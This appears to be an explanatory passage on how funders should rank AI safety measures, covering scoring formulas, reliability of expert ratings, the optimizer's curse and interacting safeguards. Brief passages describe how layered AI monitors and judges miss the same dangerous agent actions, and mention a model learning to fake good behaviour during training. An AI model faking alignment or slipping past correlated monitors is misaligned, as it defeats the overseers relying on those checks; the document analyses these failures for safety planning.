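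If a measure also imposes costs on other people, the funder should subtract those costs from the benefit and divide the result by its own spending. For example, the $50 million campaign for the law discussed under resistance had a 10% chance of bringing a net benefit of $3 billion. The expected net benefit is $300 million, so the ratio is 6.

Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, measured how much a bad formula can cost. Their benchmark was

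*V* × *W* × *A* × (1 − *R*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*L* ÷ *C*

*V* is the value of what the project protects, *W* the proportional improvement, *A* the level of adoption, *R* the risk of failure, *L* the years until benefits begin, *r* the discount rate and *C* the cost. The simulations used realistic ranges for these quantities, taken from 129 real projects, and generated a thousand sets of 100 projects for each formula and budget. The benefits of the projects that each formula selected were then compared.

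Pannell and Gibson found that adding weighted scores instead of multiplying, or leaving out cost or effectiveness, often lost 30 to 50% of the possible benefits. The worst cases lost up to 80%, and losses were larger when the budget was smaller. For most of the variables, they chose the weights that brought the weighted sum closest to their benchmark, so weights chosen in practice would probably do worse. However, they assumed that the benchmark's formula and inputs were correct. AI safety has no comparable set of evaluated projects, and large errors in the inputs would make the choice of formula matter less.

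Buying measures in order of the right ratio can still produce the wrong set when projects are large. A funder with $1,000 million who buys in this order gets incident reporting, audits and pause preparation for $255 million, which reduces risk by 0.128 points. The remaining $745 million is too little for model security, which costs the full $1,000 million but would reduce risk by 0.20 points on its own. Finding the set that reduces risk most within a budget is a knapsack problem. A funder can solve it by hand for four measures, by comparing all 16 combinations, and with software for hundreds of proposals.

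The ratio fails here because model security is all or nothing. If the funder could buy part of it for a proportional share of the benefit, the remaining $745 million would reduce risk by another 0.149 points, for a total of 0.277. Pannell and Gibson assumed that the last project in each simulation could be part-funded in this way.

Failures of this size seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) found in simulations that ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100% of the best possible reduction, except with the smallest budgets. Simpler indices such as probability times impact sometimes achieved only 60%. The simulations assumed that the measures don't affect one another. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that working down a priority list may not give the best set of measures when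 risk reductions are uncertain and correlated.

Choosing model security over the three cheaper measures gains 0.072 points for an extra $745 million, or about 0.01 points per $100 million. A funder who expects to find a better return next year should buy the three cheaper measures and save the rest of the money.

### When an extra option changes the order

Under some methods, adding an option changes the order of the others. This happens when analysts rescale each criterion so that the best option on the list gets 100 and the worst gets 0. If they do this with the original 1-to-10 scores and add up the three results, pause preparation ranks above model security, 133 to 129.

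Now suppose somebody proposes a government-run safety laboratory, with a benefit of 7, a cost of 10 and a resistance of 6. The laboratory gets 100 and comes last, but it raises the highest cost from 8 to 10, so every difference in cost counts for less. Pause preparation's two-point advantage on cost over model security used to be worth 33 and is now worth 25. The new totals are 154 for model security and 150 for pause preparation, so adding the lowest-ranked option has reversed their order.

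Neither measure changed, so the reversal is a flaw in the method. Analysts can prevent it by fixing the ends of each scale before they see the options, for example by setting 0 at no spending and 100 at $1 billion. They can also raise the weight on cost when the range of costs grows, so that a dollar counts for as much as before. Expected risk reduction per dollar doesn't have this problem, because each measure's ratio depends only on its own figures.

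### Why crude scoring can still beat judgement

A board that finds all these formulas unreliable could easily do worse by relying on discussion and its own judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges in five studies with simple sums that put every factor on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

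| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

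Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. In another study, bank loan officers used the accounts of 60 firms to predict which would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes Dawes's test of an even cruder formula for happy relationships, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

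Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing which factors matter and bad at combining them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and officials, civil liberties groups and ballistics experts argued over particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

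This evidence is compatible with Pannell and Gibson's, because a simple sum can beat unaided judgement and still deliver a third less benefit than a better formula. But Dawes's studies mostly concerned predictions that researchers could check against later grades or diagnoses. Nobody can yet check which AI safety measures prevented a catastrophe, so the factors themselves may be wrong.

Dawes also found that the exact weights hardly matter, but said this seems to hold only when doing well on one factor doesn't tend to mean doing badly on another. Students with good test scores, for example, tend to have good grades too. But the invented measures with the largest benefits also face the most resistance, which is why a small change in one weight changed which of the four ranked first.

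A measure should rank above another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule works for any weights and needs only the order of the ratings. In Denver, it left only eight bullets to choose from. It eliminates none of the four AI measures, because each one with a higher benefit also costs more or meets more resistance. A funder would still have to estimate how large these differences are.

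## How reliable the scores are, and why the top of a ranking is overstated

Even a good formula produces a bad ranking if the scores are bad, and the scores for AI safety measures often come from very few people. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked research areas across all of technical AI safety and security. The area ranked first received three ratings of importance and four of tractability.

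### A ranking with few ratings per area

The researchers divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 experts, mostly people who had written the main papers in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well. They made 546 assessments, about five per area.

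For each area, respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statement on importance was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that spending about $10 million more on the area within two years would bring clear progress that people could measure. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

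| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
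| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

All three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. Unanimity among three people is weak evidence, because even if only half of all experts would give an area a 5, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight.

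Small panels produce extreme averages in both directions. Eight of the ranked areas had only three importance ratings, and all eight finished in the top 12 or the bottom nine. Their average importance ranged from 2.00 to 5.00, while the six areas with at least 12 ratings all averaged between 3.80 and 4.38. Some of the low scores may be deserved, since four of the bottom nine areas are about the general theory of deep learning. But the same three people may well have rated all four, in which case their shared opinion counted four times.

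The ranking covers only 76 areas, because the researchers dropped 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The dropped areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, methods for auditing AI systems, and ways to stop AI from concentrating power. Their absence doesn't mean they scored low, which matters to funders because the 272-expert Delphi panel considered the centralisation of power one of the gravest risks.

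O'Brien and colleagues also list 15 "most promising" areas, which were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two fall short on tractability. One of them, research on how language models reason, also appears on a separate list of areas that are important but hard to advance with $10 million. A funder with that amount could cite the survey to justify either backing the area or avoiding it.

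The researchers measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean, and averaged it over the two questions:

| Most agreement | Variance | Least agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden abilities that tests miss | 0.29 | AI designs that allow proofs of safety | 2.80 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 0.34 | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 2.56 |
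| Checking that interpretability methods work | 0.44 | Data centre security | 2.21 |
| Methods and metrics for evaluating models | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 0.47 | Tamper-proof hardware | 1.95 |

All five areas with the most agreement are in the top 15 for promise, partly because answers bunched near the top of a five-point scale can't differ much. The areas with the least agreement deserve a closer look than their averages suggest. Twelve experts gave provably safe designs an average of 3.92 for importance, but the variance was 2.63, so at least one of them must have given a 1 while others gave a 5. A funder would learn more from asking those experts for their reasons than from the average.

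O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe the survey's results as directional and ask readers to treat it as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that the many machine learning academics in the sample may have favoured topics popular in their field, and that the two-year horizon puts slower research at a disadvantage. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list.

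Their one confident conclusion is that funders have plenty of good opportunities, because 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents were rating fields they had chosen to work in, and few people choose a field they consider both unimportant and hopeless.

### How much raters agree

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree when they score the same items. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. A value of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the variation comes from those differences and a quarter from other sources, such as differences between raters.

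The best evidence on reliability comes from research funding, where experts also score proposed work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting with a set of 134,991. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging over several reviewers raises it, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

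reliability of an average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *n* is the number of raters. If *r* is 0.2, three raters together have a reliability of 0.43, five have 0.56 and 12 have 0.75, which researchers commonly regard as good. The Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but they typically used three to five. If AI safety experts are about as consistent as these reviewers, only six of the 76 ranked areas had enough importance ratings to reach 0.75.

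Reliability can be lower still. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used reviews by 412 scientists of 48 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 reviewers per application. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers for the overall score and 17 for "significance", the criterion most like a benefit score. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they can count past grants and publications. Raters of AI safety projects would probably also agree more about a team's record than about whether its project would reduce risk.

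However, all 48 applications eventually won funding, and it is harder to rank items that are all good. A ruler with an error of two centimetres will rank most adults correctly by height, but not a group who are all between 180 and 182 centimetres tall. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found that the reliability of one reviewer was about 0.4 across all 72 applications to an American biomedical programme, but much lower, and sometimes zero, among only the best-scoring applications.

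That objection is a fair defense of grant review in general, but it doesn't help much with choosing among the best AI safety measures. Lists of measures usually come from published work or expert interviews, so they already exclude most of the worst ideas. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. Scores are therefore more useful for cutting a list of 200 measures to 40 than for choosing two of the 40.

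Raters can also agree closely and still give unreliable scores. If every rater gives every measure a 4, they agree perfectly, but their scores don't help a funder choose between measures. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because nearly all its applications got similar scores. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships, and suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals.

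In a study of grant review, Hesselberg and colleagues found that adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, while reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less. Recruiting more eminent specialists is therefore unlikely to make scores more consistent, though it might make them more accurate.

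Clearer scales may help somewhat. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports on an experiment at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that recreated NIH review. Each reviewer was consistent in how they turned an application's weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another in how they did this. Two AI experts might likewise both expect a measure to cut some risk by a tenth, and one might score it 3 and the other 5. A guide that ties each score to a size of risk reduction would remove that disagreement, but experts could still disagree about how much the measure would reduce the risk.

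### Agreement through discussion

Discussion brings scores together, but the group may be agreeing on the wrong answer. The Wisconsin researchers measured this by putting reviewers into separate panels that discussed some of the same applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

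| Whose scores | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels, after discussion | −0.05 |

Members of each panel reached a fair amount of agreement with one another, but different panels agreed no more than expected by chance. An applicant's result therefore depended on which panel reviewed the application.

A Delphi study reduces some of the pressure to conform, because experts usually see one another's answers without names and don't have to argue with a famous colleague. They may still move towards the group's average simply because it is the average. The RAND panel had become more sceptical about most legal measures by its last round, and its experts may have learned from one another's reasons or merely followed one another. Running two separate panels on the same questions would help to tell which. If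 both ended up with similar rankings, a funder could at least rule out the possibility that the result depended on which experts happened to be chosen.

Two panels could give matching scores and both be wrong. In the laboratory trial with novices, the virologists' median forecast was almost eight times too high, and it would have been just as far off if they had all agreed on it.

### Stakes, first impressions and machine raters

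O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of their raters from people who had written important papers in each area, and told them that the results would guide funders. Many respondents were therefore judging whether their own field should get more money. The researchers hoped that asking everyone about their own field would make any bias more uniform. If every expert adds half a point to their own field, the order barely changes.

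But the bias may not be uniform. If the four people who rated tests for hacking ability each scored both questions half a point higher than other experts would have, correcting for this would lower the area's promise score from 19.13 to 15 and its rank from fifth to 27th. Nobody can check for this in the survey, because it was anonymous and different people rated different areas. Hesselberg and colleagues found little lasting harshness or leniency among grant reviewers, which is somewhat reassuring, but funders don't usually ask those reviewers whether their own field deserves money.

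A halo effect may also bias the scores. It occurs when a rater's general impression of something affects every score they give it. People who like a technology tend to judge it more beneficial and less risky, even though powerful technologies are often both beneficial and risky. An expert who likes a proposed law may likewise rate its benefit too high and its cost and resistance too low.

In the survey, areas rated as more important also tended to be rated as more tractable, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the 76 areas. One possible reason is that good researchers go into important fields, so experts see more progress there. But if experts gave higher scores on both criteria to areas they were enthusiastic about, multiplying the scores counts that enthusiasm twice. Funders can avoid this by asking different people about each criterion, as Gekker and colleagues did for their security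 projects.

A language model could rate all 105 areas hundreds of times in an afternoon. If one run had a reliability of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula would give the average of 100 runs a reliability of 0.96. But the formula assumes that raters make independent errors, and runs of the same model share whatever errors it picked up in training, so that figure would be badly misleading. A model might, for instance, rate auditing highly because so many documents recommend it, which is the mistake the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned its readers against. The model's developer may also have an interest in how it rates rules for AI developers. Before using such ratings, a funder could ask the model to predict the results of trials it hasn't seen and compare its accuracy with human experts'.

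### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 76 measures all deserve a score of 3.8. The raters have no bias, but each measure's average score has a random error of about 0.5 points, as it would with four raters whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The top-ranked measure will be the one whose raters happened to be the most generous. On average, it will score about 5.0, which is about 1.2 points too high.

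The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, and it gets stronger as the list gets longer. Their figures for three and ten options appear in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and the other two rows extend the same calculation:

| Number of equally good measures | How much the top one is overstated, as a multiple of the error | In points, if the error is 0.5 |
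|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 76 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 208 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The last row uses 208 proposals, the number in the Peregrine list. A funder who asked four people to rate each one should expect the top-rated proposal to be worse than its score.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse applies even when the measures aren't equally good. The top-scoring measure scores at least as high as the measure that is truly best, and its true value is no higher. Its score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best measure. Because the raters have no bias, that difference averages zero for the best measure. The top score is therefore, on average, either right or too high.

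The optimizer's curse is weaker when the measures' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gaps are as large as the error in the estimates, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 times the error. They had originally published 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation. If the gaps are three times as large as the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07 times the error. Few of the leading research areas in the survey are separated by gaps that large.

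Shared errors also weaken the winner's curse. Suppose two measures are equally good, and each is as likely to be scored too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score will be too high 75% of the time, and the funder will choose a measure with an inflated score. If the same mistake affects both scores, such as a wrong assumption about timelines, both will be too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's score is right on average. But a shared mistake could still make every measure on the list look worthwhile when none is.

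If every measure has the same number of raters and nothing else distinguishes them, the top-scoring measure is still the best choice. The curse matters when a funder compares the top score with something outside the list. For example, a funder might calculate that a project must cut a risk by 0.05 percentage points to break even, and fund the best of 200 proposals because its estimated reduction is 0.06. Corrected for the curse, that estimate would probably fall below 0.05.

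Dividing benefit by cost adds a second source of overstatement. If ten projects each cost $10 million but estimates of their costs range from $5 million to $20 million, the one with the $5 million estimate looks twice as cost-effective as it is. Projects at the top of such a ranking tend to have both overestimated benefits and underestimated costs.

### Pulling scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score sceptically and mix it with what the funder would have expected beforehand. In a survey, that means pulling each area's average towards the average of all areas, and pulling harder when there are fewer raters:

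corrected score = *M* + (*S* − *M*) × *B* ÷ (*B* + *W* ÷ *n*)

*M* is the overall mean, which is 3.8 for importance. *S* is the area's average score, and *n* is its number of raters. *B* is the variance of the areas' true values, and *W* is the variance between raters scoring the same area. O'Brien and colleagues don't report *B* or *W* for the whole survey, so the example uses assumed values of 0.25 for *B* and 1 for *W*.

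With three raters, *B* ÷ (*B* + *W* ÷ *n*) is 0.43, so an area's score keeps 43% of its distance from the mean. With 16 raters, it keeps 80%.

| Research area | Raters | Average importance | Corrected importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Forecasting new abilities | 3 | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4 | 4.75 | 4.28 |
| Finding hidden abilities that tests miss | 16 | 4.38 | 4.26 |
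| Testing for chemical, biological and similar dangers | 3 | 4.67 | 4.17 |

After the correction, monitoring AI agents has the highest importance score, and the gap between forecasting new abilities and finding hidden ones shrinks from 0.62 points to 0.05. The correction also raises low scores. For example, the score for one area of deep learning theory rises from 2.00, the average from three raters, to 3.03.

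The new order is uncertain too. On the same assumptions, and if errors follow a bell curve, there is only about a 57% chance that monitoring agents is more important than forecasting new abilities. The difference between them is too small to outweigh a funder's good reason to prefer forecasting, such as an unusually strong team that needs money.

Ben-Haim raises the objection that somebody has to supply the assumptions. The ones here are plausible because they imply that one rater has a reliability of 0.2, much as in grant review, and that the areas' average scores should have a variance of about 0.44, which matches the published table. But a *B* of 0.16 and a *W* of 1.5 match the table just as well, and they lower forecasting new abilities to 4.09, behind finding hidden abilities at 4.16. A *B* of 0.35 and a *W* of 0.5 also fit, and they keep forecasting in first place with 4.61. The researchers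 could largely settle which values are right by publishing the variance of the ratings for every area instead of only those with the most and least agreement.

The same reasoning casts more doubt on the tractability scores. The areas' average tractability scores have a variance of about 0.24. If *W* is again 1, disagreement between raters would by itself produce nearly 0.19 of that. So the experts may have detected hardly any real difference between areas in how much $10 million would achieve, even though tractability counts for half of the promise score.

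The overall mean may also be the wrong value to pull a score towards. Experts rated most kinds of testing highly, so if only a few rated a particular kind, a funder could reasonably pull its score towards the average for testing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate averages for groups as well as for the whole list. The funder would then also have to justify the choice of groups.

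Ben-Haim suggests an alternative that needs no estimate of *B*. The funder sets a threshold for a good enough score, then chooses the area whose score could be overstated the most and still reach it. Suppose the threshold is 4 and overstatement is measured in standard errors, the typical error for a given number of raters. With *W* at 1, the standard error is 0.58 points for forecasting new abilities and 0.33 for monitoring agents. Forecasting could be overstated by 1.7 standard errors and still reach 4, while monitoring could be overstated by 2, so monitoring is the safer choice. If the threshold is 4.5, forecasting is safer, at 0.9 standard errors to monitoring's 0.5. The method suits a funder who mainly wants to avoid a bad choice, but the threshold is as open to argument as the variances are.

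### More raters, common items and ranges of rank

Getting enough ratings would be cheap compared with the grants that depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues told respondents to expect about ten minutes per category. At that rate, having 12 people rate each of the 20 categories would take 40 hours of expert time, or $8,000 at $200 an hour, while each area in the survey is a candidate for $10 million.

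Recruiting experts is harder, since about nine in ten of those invited did not take part. If each person rated as many areas as the 53 respondents did on average, it would take about 120 people to get 12 ratings for each of the 105 areas, even with the ratings spread evenly. The researchers suggest paying participants next time.

A funder could save effort by rating in two rounds. A few raters would score the whole list, then a dozen new raters would score only the top 20. Reviewers are fairly good at recognising weak proposals, so the first round shouldn't lose many of the best. The second round also reduces the overstatement at the top of the ranking. A measure that reached the top 20 because its first raters were generous won't necessarily get generous raters again, so the new scores give a fair estimate of each measure if the funder leaves out the old ones. The highest new score will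 still tend to be too high, but by much less, because it is chosen from only 20 measures with 12 raters each.

Asking every expert to rate a few common areas would help the analyst tell whether high scores reflect good research or a generous panel. If the people who rate hacking tests score the common areas half a point higher than everyone else does, the analyst can subtract half a point from their other scores. Some experts would have to rate areas outside their specialty. In grant review, that doesn't seem to make agreement worse, but a mathematician's opinion of data centre security may still be uninformed, so the common areas should be ones that most AI researchers understand. Scores on the common areas wouldn't reveal experts who favour only their own field, so respondents should also report which areas they work in.

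Published rankings should also give a range of places for each item. Finding hidden abilities came sixth in the survey, with 16 raters who mostly agreed. If its average importance were off by up to two standard errors in either direction, it could have come anywhere from fourth to 14th. For forecasting new abilities, with three raters and the assumed *W* of 1, the range is first to 18th. Both ranges are too narrow because they leave out errors in tractability and in the scores of all the other areas.

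Analysts often calculate such ranges by drawing raters at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ranking thousands of times. This fails for very small panels. If an item has three raters and all of them gave it a 5, every draw will average 5, so a score based on only three ratings would look like the most certain in the survey. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable for the top-ranked item, because they ignore that it was chosen for its high score. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and intervals that account for this selection.

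Some broad differences would remain despite these problems. Four areas of evaluation research with 14 to 16 raters each averaged about 4.1 for importance, while four areas of deep learning theory with three raters each averaged about 2.3. That gap is about three times the standard error for three raters, so it is probably not due to chance, although biased panels could explain part of it.

Where ranges overlap, a funder needs another way to choose. Forscher and colleagues mention a lottery among research proposals that pass a quality threshold, which would save much of the cost of review. A lottery makes more sense for hundreds of small grants than for two large ones. A funder making only a few grants could instead compare the leading measures by cost, team strength, or how well the measures would work together.

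## Why the best measures one by one may not make the best portfolio

Anyone who funds measures from the top of a ranked list assumes that how much each one achieves doesn't depend on which others are adopted. Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024), in *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, point out that every method that values a portfolio by adding up its projects' scores relies on this assumption. They simulated choices among 30 projects, with 30 interactions that made some combinations worth more or less than the sum of their parts. When the interactions were strong, ignoring them produced portfolios worth on average only half as much as the best one, with about 12 of the 30 decisions wrong. Ignoring weak interactions did much less damage.

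### How measures affect one another

Two measures are substitutes if adopting one makes the other less useful, like two filters that block the same dangerous requests to a chatbot. They are complements if each makes the other more useful. Whistleblower protections complement a duty to report accidents, because accidents are harder for a company to hide if its staff can safely speak up.

A prerequisite is a measure that another measure needs in order to achieve anything. For example, tracking chips is a prerequisite for capping the computing power used to train AI, because a government can't enforce the cap until it knows who has the chips.

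Diminishing returns mean that each repeat of the same measure achieves less than the last. If one team of outside testers finds 60 of a model's 100 flaws, a second team that finds 60% of the remaining flaws will add only 24.

Measures can also work against each other. In some of the simulations where projects strongly undercut one another, adding up their scores led to a portfolio worse than funding nothing.

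### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two safeguards each stop half of all attempts to misuse a model. If their misses are independent, the second stops half of what gets past the first, and together they stop 75%. If both miss the same attempts, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 50%.

Suppose a third safeguard stops only 30% of attempts, but its misses are independent of the others'. Together with either of the first two, it stops 65%. If the two stronger safeguards miss the same attempts, a funder who buys the top two on the list gets 50% protection instead of 65%.

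Correlated failures matter even more when there are many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the second case, using all ten is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

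Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques for aligning AI with human intentions fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. The same five conditions could defeat all three, including a model learning early to fake good behaviour. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only definite weakness these two share is that a model may apply what it learned in training in dangerous ways elsewhere. The analysis is theoretical and, they say, exploratory, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

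Experiments on simpler safeguards also show correlated failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 1.1% would have got past both. When Yang paired one of the judges with a fixed set of rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

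A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a combined system. Extra rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but a system that combined the rules with three AI judges stopped no more actions after the extra rules were added. Being different from the other safeguards isn't enough either, since the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Yang's test also had no attackers looking for gaps, and someone who knows the rules can try to get around them.

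Buying AI checks from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found that the models' errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. But AI-written software has a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five AI-written versions of a program improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

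The problem may also grow over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A funder who already supports one AI monitor should therefore expect a second to add much less than its accuracy suggests. They should consider a different kind of safeguard, such as limits on what an agent can access.

### A treaty and the means to verify it

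Substitutes make a ranked list look better than it is, while complements can make it miss the best option entirely. A treaty that limits dangerous AI development may achieve little if no country can tell whether the others are obeying it. Technology for checking what a country's chips are doing may also achieve little without a treaty to enforce. With invented figures:

| What is adopted | Risk reduction |
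|---|---|
| Treaty alone | 0.2 points |
| Verification alone | 0.1 points |
| Treaty and verification | 3 points |
| Outside audits alone | 0.5 points |
| Incident reporting alone | 0.4 points |
| Audits and incident reporting | 0.9 points |

Suppose all four measures cost the same and a funder can afford two. The treaty and verification come last when scored separately, so the funder funds audits and incident reporting. That reduces risk by 0.9 points, less than a third of what the two rejected measures would have achieved together.

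### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

A measure's marginal contribution is the extra risk reduction from adding it to the measures already in place, so it depends on the order of adoption. The treaty contributes 0.2 points if it comes first and 2.9 if it follows verification, while verification contributes 0.1 points if it comes first and 2.8 if it follows the treaty.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the average of a measure's marginal contributions over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two measures there are only two orders:

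| Order | Treaty adds | Verification adds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty first | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Verification first | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The two Shapley values add up to 3 points, the total for the pair. If each measure's credit is instead what would be lost without it, the treaty and verification get 5.7 points in total. The same method gives too little credit to two safeguards that miss the same attempts. Removing either one changes nothing, so each gets no credit, although together they stop 50% of attempts. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. The world would still have had calculus if one of them had not invented it, so this method gives neither man any credit, but the Shapley value gives each of them half.

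Sempere thinks funders should also use Shapley values to choose projects. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If both support the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because it would fail if either withdrew. If both try to maximise the difference they make, they may choose the joint project and do 15 units of good instead of 20. Its Shapley value is only 7.5 for each of them, compared with 10 for a separate project, so Shapley values correctly favour the separate projects.

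This works while both are still deciding. If Bob has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice does 15 units of good by completing it and only 10 by paying for her own, so she should complete it. A defender of Shapley values can treat Bob's payment as fixed, but then Alice's Shapley value equals her marginal contribution. Sempere's argument is more persuasive for large funders who deal with one another every year. If one always waits for others to pay first, the others may start holding back too.

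Shapley values are also a poor way to select a portfolio. For the three safeguards that stop 50%, 50% and 30% of attempts, where the first two miss the same ones, the Shapley values are 22.5, 22.5 and 20 percentage points. Choosing the two with the highest values gives 50% protection, while choosing one of them and the third safeguard gives 65%. The duplicates score highest because a Shapley value averages the protection a safeguard adds over every order in which the three could be added, and each duplicate gets credit for the orders in which it comes before the other.

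Shapley values also depend on how people count the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Shapley values are better suited to sharing credit or costs among organisations that have already agreed on a portfolio and on who counts as a participant.

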